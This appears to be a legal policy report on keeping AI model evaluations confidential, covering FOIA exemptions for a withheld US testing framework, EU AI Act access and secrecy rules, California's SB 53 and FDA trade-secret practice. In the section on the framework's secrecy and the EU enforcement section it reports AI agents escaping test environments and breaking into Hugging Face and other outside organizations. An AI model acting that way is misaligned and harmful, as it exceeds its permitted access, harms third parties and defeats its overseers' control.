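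Innocent explanations are possible. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or officials may have classified the text later. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, if a senior official directs the decision and considers each document separately. The framework might also quote classified thresholds, though the agencies could then black out those passages and release the rest. Sharing the text with companies does not prove that it is unclassified, since people outside government can hold security clearances.

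Judges usually accept an agency's sworn explanation if it is reasonably specific, fits the exemption, and faces no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated this test in another case. The official's remark gives Protect Democracy some contrary evidence, which most people who challenge a national security claim lack. The group could still lose, because judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about what would harm the country.

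### Exemption 3 and the 2015 cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute tells agencies to withhold. Congress has passed such statutes for some records on dangerous pathogens, for example. The agencies relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which encourages companies to send the government data about cyberattacks. The act protects the companies from certain lawsuits over this sharing and exempts what they send from FOIA.

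The act does not seem to cover the framework. Its FOIA protection applies when someone shares with the government "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a software vulnerability or an attacker's method, or "defensive measures", such as a technique for blocking the attack. A set of rules that the government wrote for AI developers does not obviously fit either term. The partner lists did begin with information from companies, but a customer's name is not normally a threat indicator. To bring the lists under the act, the government would have to argue that giving defenders early access to a model is a defensive measure.

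Officials sometimes claim Exemptions 1 and 3 for the same reason, so the two claims succeed or fail together. In a September 2025 ruling, the judge found that both claims depended on whether release would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods (summarized in Justice Department, 2025). The Exemption 3 claim against Protect Democracy depends less on the Exemption 1 claim, because the 2015 act protects threat data whether or not it is classified. If a judge rejected the classification, the government could still win on Exemption 3, but it would have to show that the records are the kind of information the act describes.

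The act was still in force on December 8, 2026. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress let it lapse for about six weeks before renewing it for short periods. A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 extended it to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, refused to support a long renewal without a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). On December 8, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap bill that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major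 cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

A lapse would probably not make the 30 withheld records public. A clause in the act preserves its protections for information shared under it before the expiry date, and all 30 records date from periods when it was in force. A lapse would matter more for future reports to GOLD EAGLE, because a company that found a dangerous flaw after the act expired could not count on the same protection from FOIA or lawsuits. According to Protect Democracy, one senior official said the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

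### Exemption 5: internal advice

Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal documents that they could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The agencies cited three privileges under it. The deliberative process privilege protects advice and drafts that officials write before reaching a decision, so that they can speak frankly. The attorney-client privilege protects legal advice. According to the D.C. Circuit, the presidential communications privilege protects documents that reflect the president's own decision-making and that he believes should remain confidential.

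The draft executive order fits this exemption well because it came before the decision and, according to the agencies, includes discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Releasing it could reveal which legal doubts the lawyers raised and how the White House answered them. But the agencies pointed to no other document on the programs' legal basis. If they have no other, members of the public cannot find out through a records request which statute authorizes the review.

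The case for withholding the finished framework is much weaker. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the deliberative privilege does not cover the final opinions and rules that an agency actually applies, partly because the public should not live under secret law. The presidential privilege can cover final documents. But in 2013, in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department*, a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign development that officials had circulated widely in the government. Sharing a text with private companies would seem to weaken the claim of confidentiality even more. The government could reply that the framework is voluntary and so not law, but its recent use of export controls to force a developer's models offline makes that reply less convincing.

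### Exemption 4 before and after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 is the main protection for developers' own secrets. It covers "trade secrets and commercial or financial information obtained from a person" when the information is privileged or confidential, and a company counts as a person. FOIA does not define "confidential", and the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* recounts how the courts have changed their interpretation of it.

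In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that submitted it. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the same court limited this test to information that companies had to provide. An agency could withhold information that a company had volunteered as long as the company did not customarily make it public.

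*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) ended the harm test. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department for the yearly amount of food stamps redeemed at each participating store. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a trial, a judge found the predicted competitive harm too speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department did not appeal, so a grocery trade group took up the case and won in the Supreme Court. The Court held that "confidential" means private or secret, as an ordinary dictionary of the 1960s defined it. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

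The Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide* reduces the new test to three questions. An agency first asks whether the company customarily keeps the information private. If it does not, the information is not confidential. If it does, the agency asks whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality. If so, the information is confidential. If there was no assurance, the agency asks whether the government had indicated that it would publish the information. If it had, the information is not confidential unless other facts outweigh the warning. If the government was silent, the information is confidential.

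The change affected AI testing less than it affected most regulation, because developers give CAISI material voluntarily and the D.C. Circuit's 1992 rule would already have protected most of what they keep private. Under the Justice Department's second and third questions, an assurance of confidentiality in the withheld framework would strengthen developers' claims under Exemption 4, while a notice that the government will publish certain results would weaken them. Developers that were not at the August meeting cannot tell which the framework contains, which gives them a reason to want it made public.

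The trusted partner records show the limits of Exemption 4. A developer may well keep its customer list private, but the emails identify partners cleared for access, and the government decides which partners to clear. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a similar claim for the names of banks that had borrowed from the Federal Reserve and the amounts they had borrowed. The court reasoned that the central bank had created this information when it made the loans, so the information had not been "obtained" from anyone. The ruling is a serious problem for the government's Exemption 4 claim, although it does not bind judges in Washington and the emails may include more from the companies' lists than the loan records did from the banks' applications.

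### The foreseeable harm dispute

Competitive harm may still matter under the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, even though *Argus Leader* seemed to make it irrelevant three years later. Under the Act, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The Supreme Court did not apply this rule in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had made its request before the rule took effect.

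Judges soon disagreed about what the rule requires under Exemption 4. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a judge in California held that the protected interest is confidentiality itself. On that view, any release of confidential information causes harm, so the 2016 rule adds almost nothing. A month later, in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Customs and Border Protection*, a judge in Washington held that an agency must explain how release would harm an interest such as the company's business, which could discourage others from giving the government information.

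The Washington reading seems better, because Congress presumably meant the 2016 rule to require something the exemption did not already require. That reading would also have sensible results for AI testing, since an agency could easily describe the harm from releasing a current safeguard design but would struggle to do so for a three-year-old description of a model the company had since withdrawn.

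The rule does not apply to Exemption 3, because the 2016 act expressly leaves secrecy under other statutes unchanged. If a judge accepts the government's claim under the 2015 cybersecurity law, the agencies therefore do not have to show that release would harm anyone.

### The Trade Secrets Act and company suits

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not forbid it to release them. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose confidential business information that they learned in their work, unless a law authorizes the disclosure. An offender can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The D.C. Circuit has held that the act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 covers, so an agency can't release an Exemption 4 document unless another law allows it. Agencies can also argue that the foreseeable harm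 rule doesn't apply to these documents because the act already prohibits their release.

The act covers federal officers and employees and a few other narrow groups, but not contractors in general. If CAISI hired an outside company to attack a model's safeguards, the developer would need some other protection against leaks by that company's staff, such as a nondisclosure agreement.

A company can also sue to block a release before it happens, in what is called a reverse-FOIA suit. The leading case is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, a defense contractor, sued to stop the government from releasing reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gave Chrysler a right to sue. But the company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency decisions, and argue that the release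 would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

A company can sue to stop a release only if it knows about the release beforehand. Since 1987, Executive Order 12,600 has required agencies to notify a company before they release information it has marked as confidential, and to give it a chance to object. This procedure works well for ordinary FOIA requests, which move slowly and leave a written record, but it does not prevent theft or accidental disclosure by email. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can block an unlawful release but cannot award damages for one that has already happened.

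### Four items from one test

If CAISI tests an unreleased model and a reporter asks for everything CAISI has about the test, the request could cover the model's weights, a design document, a test score and a software flaw. FOIA would treat each differently.

The weights stay on the developer's servers, and CAISI only sends prompts. FOIA covers agency records, which *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) defined as records that an agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. CAISI has neither created nor obtained the weights, so they are not agency records. A contractual right to inspect them would probably not change this. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the data of federally funded diabetes researchers were not agency records, although the government had a right to obtain them. The developer therefore does not need an exemption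 to keep the weights from being released, which is a stronger position than relying on one.

If the government copied the weights onto its own machines, the developer would lose this advantage. The reports about the framework mention a high-security environment but do not make clear whose it is. A requester might argue that the government's copy is an agency record. The developer would have a very good Exemption 4 claim, because the weights are secret, valuable and obtained from a company, but it would depend on officials to assert the exemption properly.

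A design document that the developer sends to CAISI is an agency record from the start. CAISI obtained it from a person and uses it for official work. If it explains how the company builds its safeguard filters, it satisfies the first of the Justice Department's questions, and a confidentiality agreement satisfies the second. Exemption 4 then applies, the Trade Secrets Act forbids a voluntary release, and the developer can sue if officials disagree. CAISI would still have to release any part it could reasonably separate, such as a paragraph the company had already published with an earlier model.

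The score is harder for the developer to protect. CAISI produced it, so it is an agency record, but CAISI did not obtain it from a person in any ordinary sense. If a model completes 31 of 50 hacking tasks, the result describes the company's product, but CAISI wrote the tasks, ran the test and counted the successes. Exemption 4 might still cover the score if it would reveal something the company had submitted in confidence. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold Boeing's documents on the 737 MAX airliner, along with some of the agency's own comments that would have revealed Boeing's information. Before launch, a score might similarly reveal an unannounced model and what it can do. After launch, that argument mostly no longer applies, and a company has little legal basis for hiding a score just because it is bad.

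The government has better options. It could withhold a draft report on the score under Exemption 5, although that exemption generally doesn't protect facts that officials can separate from their advice. It could also classify the score. The tester therefore largely decides whether to publish an embarrassing result, and it may have its own reasons not to, especially if the score comes from a badly designed test.

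The fourth item is the most dangerous to release. During the test, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in another company's widely used web browser, and that company may not know the flaw exists. If CAISI's staff record the flaw, their note is an agency record. Exemption 4 fits poorly because nobody submitted the information and it isn't the developer's trade secret.

Exemption 2 might once have helped, because for decades lower courts let agencies use it to withhold internal information that could help people break the law. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court limited it to rules and practices about personnel. The dispute concerned maps showing how far an explosion at a naval base in Washington state might reach. The Court acknowledged that its ruling could force officials to look for other ways to protect such information, and mentioned classification as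 one option.

CAISI would have to do the same with the browser flaw. If the developer found it and reported it to GOLD EAGLE, the 2015 act would probably protect it from disclosure, because a security vulnerability is a threat indicator. If CAISI found it in its own test, its protection under the act is less certain, because no one outside the government has shared anything. Officials could classify the flaw if it relates to national security, but then they might have trouble telling the browser's maker how to fix it. FOIA thus protects a developer's design document more reliably than a finding that could harm millions of browser users. If the flaw were fixed quickly, as the ChatGPT Agent flaws were, there would be much less to protect.

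### Arguments over the framework's secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that a thief could use a list of trusted partners to find organizations with early access to a powerful model. Some of those partners will have weaker security than the developer. In the Mythos intrusion of April 2026, outsiders got in with the help of a contractor's credentials. Partners might also face pressure from customers or foreign governments that wanted the same access.

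A second argument is that developers could exploit the rules. If the framework explained exactly which abilities bring a model under review, a company could train or test its model to stay just below the thresholds. A foreign intelligence service might also learn from them which attacks the NSA fears most. The argument has some merit, but the executive order puts the thresholds in a separate classified process, and Protect Democracy has said that it does not want them. The argument would justify blacking out a few lines of the framework, but not withholding all seven pages.

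Supporters of secrecy can also point out that participation is voluntary, so a company that feared its terms would be published might refuse to take part. Companies may also speak more freely in private. But the framework appears to be a common set of rules, so publishing it would not reveal what any one company had told the government.

Protect Democracy's main objection is that no one can check undisclosed rules. Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and a company rejected as a trusted partner cannot know why. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration has used its regulatory power to play companies against one another. In its August request, the nonprofit also cited reporting that the president took a close interest in how much companies gave to his political causes. It offered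 no evidence that a donation had influenced access to a model, but argued that outsiders can't rule this out while the criteria and the names are secret.

The secrecy may also make testing worse. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy contrasts these disclosures with the secrecy of the framework, which prevents researchers now working on such escapes from knowing whether the government's review tests for them. The comparison is imperfect, because explaining a past failure is different from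 revealing a test still in use. But the framework is a set of procedures, which could be published without revealing the test questions.

On this evidence, withholding every word is hard to justify. The government could publish the framework with any thresholds blacked out and withhold the partners' names for longer. The names should become less sensitive with time. The earliest of the 28 messages dates from June 25, and a partner's early access to a model matters much less to a thief once anyone can buy access to it. A partner that the government has since cleared for a newer, unreleased model would be an exception, and officials could explain that to a judge one name at a time.

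## Confidentiality duties in European Union and California AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets a public body demand access to a developer's model and requires that body to keep what it learns secret. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a developer that distrusts the tester can withhold its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. In the EU, refusal can lead to a fine, so the developer must rely on the legal duty of secrecy. The developer benefits because the duty is public, no new supervisor can renegotiate it, and it binds people who never signed an agreement with the company.

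California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, is much narrower. It makes developers publish and report certain information but gives the state no power to test a model.

### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones have extra obligations because these models may pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as a major cyberattack or a biological incident. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

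The European Commission's milder power is to request documents. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, allows it to request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. Each request must include a legal basis, a purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

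The stronger power is to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) or by other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

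### How an evaluation would run

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, contains the detailed rules. Beyond source code, the Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Each request must suit the aims of the evaluation, and a formal decision must specify the technical means and conditions. The regulation leaves open whether the weights must stay on the developer's servers, which may be the term developers care about most.

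The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. UK AISI has to rely on a developer's promise for this. But the developer's log is one of the few things that might reveal an evaluator copying material he shouldn't, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log instead.

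The Commission has to consider an outside expert's ties to developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert has proper security procedures or access to them. The developer can object that an expert lacks the required independence or skill, but it cannot veto the appointment. If an expert fails to protect confidential information, the Commission may end the appointment, though the information may already have been disclosed by then.

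Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's results. A developer facing a fine can see the documents cited against it, with other companies' secrets removed, and has at least 21 days to reply. It has no general right to see the Commission's internal papers, which might include the working notes for a badly designed test. If the evaluation doesn't lead to a fine, perhaps nobody outside the Commission will check it.

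### Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of secrecy on the Commission, national regulators, the bodies that certify AI products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text, *Article 78*. The last group includes contractors, whom the US Trade Secrets Act mostly does not cover.

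Article 78 protects trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. It also protects inspections and investigations, legal proceedings, classified information, and "public and national security interests". Under the security clause, officials could treat a hazardous finding as confidential simply because releasing it would endanger the public. This could cover the browser flaw, which fits FOIA's exemptions poorly.

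Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete the data once they no longer need it.

A developer can use the first duty to argue against handing over its weights if evaluators could get the same result through an interface. The second has no stated standard. The third is weaker than it sounds, because the Commission has five years after an offense to impose a fine, and each formal step, including a request for model access, restarts that period. The limit is ten years, or longer if a court case is pending, so the Commission could argue that it needs its test records for a decade. Most training secrets would be worth little by then, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous might be just as harmful.

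Article 78 does not override the part of EU trade secrets law that protects journalists and people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. It also does not stop authorities from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article does not require them to ask the developer first or tell it afterward.

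A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 protects companies too well because regulators may disclose information only when "strictly necessary", while companies can claim secrecy with little evidence. The first point misreads the article, which uses those words to limit what authorities may collect. The second is stronger, though the July regulation partly addresses it. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to justify its secrecy claim for each document and supply a version that can be released. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. It can also release a real secret when there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. These rules don't cover evaluations that take place before proceedings begin.

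### What has happened since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. He found the requests more complicated than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions.

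The AI Office made more requests after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations during tests that summer. It found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

By early December, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations might open in December or January. Article 78 has therefore not yet been tested in the situation that would matter most to developers, when officials hold a leading company's weights or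 safeguard designs.

The cases may also show how far the Commission's powers reach. The Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. If they are right, the Commission might have trouble demanding the unreleased models that CAISI and UK AISI routinely see. The July regulation does let the Commission order a developer to keep an unreleased model off the market, but only if the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of a violation.

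The AI Office will need outside help to run evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A group led by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is developing its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One member, SecureBio, had already won a contract for similar work from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). In November, the consultancy Capgemini became the leader of another group, which will work on AI safety and cyber risk (Woollacott, 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*). The tender for this kind of work called for new tools that are "private to the Commission" (AuftragSelect, *Artificial intelligence act*), but the contractors who write the tests will know their contents.

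### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Commission will probably not take part in most outside testing in the EU. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code's only guidance is that this can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match these to their three access levels, but this is their own interpretation, and the AI Office can read the code differently.

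The code also asks developers to consider the security risks of giving evaluators access and to take suitable measures, but it doesn't prescribe a particular setup. Charnock and colleagues suggest methods used in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, document rooms on the company's premises, escorts, and records of who opened which file. A developer can insist on all of these with an evaluator it has hired but not with the Commission, which may even tell it to turn off this record-keeping.

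The AI Office is working out who should count as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their expertise and their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office discussed the plan with experts from 19 organizations in July and published its report in October.

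The European Commission is also considering "embedded" evaluators, independent people with employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. In its *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop, the Commission asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay the evaluators' reports, and for how long. It also asks whether a report should indicate what is missing and whether the gap affects the conclusions. That requirement seems sensible, and the Commission could adopt it for its own evaluations.

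### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators.

Under California's SB 53, the developer decides what to redact. The law firm ZwillGen lists four permitted grounds: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* says the developer must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing and roughly why, but they have to trust the company that the reason is a good one. The US government offered readers less when it withheld all seven pages of its testing framework.

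Large developers send other information privately to the California Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

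SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from companies' internal use of their models, and certain employee reports from the California Public Records Act, according to the legislative digest published by CalMatters. Members of the public therefore can't get them through a state records request. The exemption covers whole categories, so the state doesn't have to show that releasing a particular report would cause harm, even if the report is old and the company has withdrawn the model. The law does require California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized, aggregated information on incidents each year from 2027.

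### Both laws against the four ways out

SB 53 restricts lawful disclosure more tightly than EU law does. The EU's freedom-of-information law, Regulation 1049/2001, lets EU citizens and residents request the Commission's documents. Officials can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. They must refuse if release would harm public security, so a dangerous finding is better protected from these requests than a trade secret is.

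When the Commission moves to fine a developer under EU law, it normally opens its complete file, which may include other companies' secrets, to a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the developer. California's law has no such procedure. If Hugging Face volunteered its records of the July intrusion, for example, OpenAI's outside experts could probably read them in full. Under the regulation, volunteering the records would count as agreeing to this. The experts must keep the contents from OpenAI, and for three years after the investigation they must tell the Commission if they go to work for OpenAI or a competitor.

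Both laws give general instructions for preventing break-ins. SB 53 requires the emergency office to protect internal-use reports from unauthorized access, and Article 78 requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining what is adequate for model weights that a foreign government wants to steal. Article 78 also sets no deadline for telling a developer about a breach. California's task is easier because it holds summaries and incident reports, which a thief couldn't use to run a model.

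The rules for insiders are somewhat better. Article 339 of the EU's main treaty requires EU officials to keep professional secrets even after they leave their jobs, and the July regulation extends that duty to appointed experts. SB 53 limits internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. Neither law covers the know-how that evaluators may carry from one developer to the next. SecureBio's contracts with two governments show how few specialists there are and how often the same ones will see sensitive material, though the contracts are not evidence of a leak.

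Both laws leave the most gaps around sharing information with other government bodies. California may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. It must consider the risks to trade secrets and security when it does, but its public records exemption doesn't bind federal agencies, so a report sent to one would come under FOIA instead. The EU law's clause on sharing with foreign partners refers to "regulatory authorities". Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is a regulator in the usual sense, so it is unclear whether the Commission could use the clause to send them an evaluation.

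A developer whose secrets leak from the Commission has a remedy, since EU institutions must pay for damage they cause unlawfully. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the EU's highest court held the Commission liable for half the losses of Stanley Adams, a whistleblower at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The company had identified him from documents that the Commission handed over during an investigation. A developer would have to prove that the leak came from the Commission and put a figure on the harm, which could be difficult if the only evidence was that a competitor's next model was better than expected.

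## Drug company secrets at the Food and Drug Administration

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its formula, its manufacturing methods and the results of its trials. Much of this would be valuable to a competitor. The agency regularly receives more than 1,500 submissions a day, according to *Information Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The FDA has detailed, public confidentiality rules that are stricter than anything the American AI testers have made public, but it has not always followed them.

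### What the law forbids

Section 301(j) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 331(j)) bars people from revealing, or using to their own advantage, what they learn through the FDA's reviews about "any method or process which as a trade secret is entitled to protection". Officials may still share this information within the FDA's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, and with a court when it is relevant to a case under the act. Because the ban applies to "any person", it covers contractors, whom the Trade Secrets Act mostly leaves out. A chemist who used a company's process for a side business would break the law even if he never told anyone.

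The FDA's regulations in eCFR's *Public Information* define two kinds of protected material (21 CFR 20.61). A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making a product, and it must come from innovation or substantial effort. Confidential commercial information is any valuable information that a business uses and customarily keeps strictly confidential. An AI developer's training recipe would probably be a trade secret, while its customer list and launch dates would be confidential commercial information.

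The FDA may not release trade secrets about manufacturing or confidential commercial information to the public, but it can share the commercial information more freely. It may give that information to a foreign regulator that promises in writing to protect it, if sharing would serve public health. Sharing trade secrets normally requires the owner's written permission. The U.S. Code makes an exception for foreign governments that the United States has certified as having the "demonstrated ability" to protect them. No official below the FDA's commissioner may make that certification.

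Other federal agencies must agree in writing not to share FDA records without permission, and they generally can't get manufacturing secrets. Contractors sign agreements that can cover storage, copying, subcontractors and how long they may keep the material. Congress can get everything, but only if the chair of a committee or subcommittee asks. NIST has published no comparable terms for CAISI.

### Notice before release

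Stamping a page "confidential" does not oblige the FDA to keep it secret. The agency can promise confidentiality only through a published regulation, so an official can't privately promise it to a company. The commissioner may release many other records that are exempt from mandatory disclosure, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

A company can designate material in writing as exempt from FOIA under Exemption 4, and the designation lasts 10 years. Before releasing such material, the FDA tries to notify the company, as federal agencies generally must, and gives it 10 working days to object. If the FDA rejects the objection, it sends the company a copy of what it plans to release and waits five more working days. A lawsuit filed in that time stops the release until all appeals are over.

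If the FDA refuses a request and the requester sues, the agency requires the company to join the case and defend its own secrets. If it doesn't join, the FDA may treat this as a sign that the company has given up its claim. CAISI might benefit from a similar rule, since its budget is small and the developer's staff best understand why a filter setting is sensitive.

The FDA releases more once it approves a drug. Under 21 CFR 314.430, the public can get a summary of the evidence on safety and effectiveness, along with study protocols and reports of side effects, minus any trade secrets. The full safety and effectiveness data generally become available later, for instance when the FDA could first approve a generic copy. Manufacturing methods and exact formulas normally stay secret. An AI tester could similarly publish test results after a model's launch while withholding training methods and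 safeguard designs.

### How a drug master file works

The FDA sometimes needs secrets from two companies that don't want to share them with each other. For example, a chemical firm might make an active ingredient by an unusual process and sell it to a drug maker for its tablets. The FDA has to judge the process before it can approve the tablets. But if the drug maker learned the process, it could make the ingredient itself or take the method to a cheaper supplier.

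The chemical firm can solve this problem with a drug master file, which it sends straight to the FDA. The file describes the manufacturing process, the quality controls and the factory. The law does not require anyone to create one, and the agency can't access it without a letter of authorization, according to a presentation by the FDA (2025). The FDA reads the file only when someone's application depends on it, and ordinarily neither approves nor rejects it on its own.

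The supplier writes the letter of authorization, sends it to the drug maker and puts a copy in the master file. The drug maker then includes its copy in its application, as the consultancy Certara explains in *Placement of DMF Reference Letters*. The master file must list everyone who may rely on it and identify by volume and page number what each may use. The supplier can also limit permission to particular products, according to FindLaw's *Drug master files*, which reproduces the regulation (21 CFR 314.420).

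FDA reviewers then read the supplier's file alongside the drug maker's application. Under the agency's guideline *Drug Master Files*, if they find a problem with the process, they send the details to the supplier and tell the drug maker only the general subject. The drug maker learns that its application is held up, and roughly why, without learning the secret. It has permission to rely on the file but no special right to read it.

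The FDA restricts this arrangement for biological products such as vaccines and antibodies. A 2024 rule, *Biologics License Applications and Master Files*, generally bars a company applying to sell one from using a master file for the active substance or the finished product. The agency expects the license holder to know and control how it makes the product, partly because small changes in the process can change the product.

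### A master file for AI suppliers

AI developers also depend on outside suppliers, including companies that sell training data or safety filters. For example, a biosecurity firm might sell a classifier that detects requests for help with pathogens, trained on thousands of dangerous questions and answers that the firm collected. That collection would be a trade secret, and it would also be useful to someone planning an attack. A tester would want to see it, along with any weaknesses the firm knows about, but the firm would have good reason not to give either to every developer that buys the classifier.

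With a master file, the firm could send this material directly to CAISI or UK AISI and authorize its use in testing one named model. If the testers found a group of requests the classifier missed, they would give the firm the examples and tell the developer that the classifier was weak in a certain area. Other developers could rely on the same file, so fewer copies of the dangerous examples would exist.

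This would work best for parts that a tester can examine separately, such as a classifier. Training data is more like the active substance of a biological product, because it shapes the behavior of the whole model in ways that are hard to predict from a description. A developer that couldn't inspect the data might be unable to tell why its model had gone wrong. Even with a classifier, the developer may need enough detail to protect its users while the supplier works on a fix.

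A master file also doesn't protect the secrets from the government. It would put material from many suppliers in one place, and CAISI has no law like section 301(j) written for its work. Suppliers might hesitate to submit material, given the FDA's history.

### The chemist who traded on drug approvals

Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist since 1996, had access through his job to DARRTS, the agency's password-protected system for tracking drug applications. From about July 2006 to March 2011, he checked the progress of applications and traded the companies' shares before the FDA announced its decisions. He made profits and avoided losses totaling more than $3.7 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012). He pleaded guilty to securities fraud and making false statements, and a judge sentenced him to five years in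 prison.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2011) alleged that he had traded before at least 27 announcements about 19 companies. He bought shares before 19 positive announcements, and before the other eight he bet on a fall or sold shares to avoid a loss. None of the seven brokerage accounts he used was in his own name, and one belonged to his 84-year-old mother in China.

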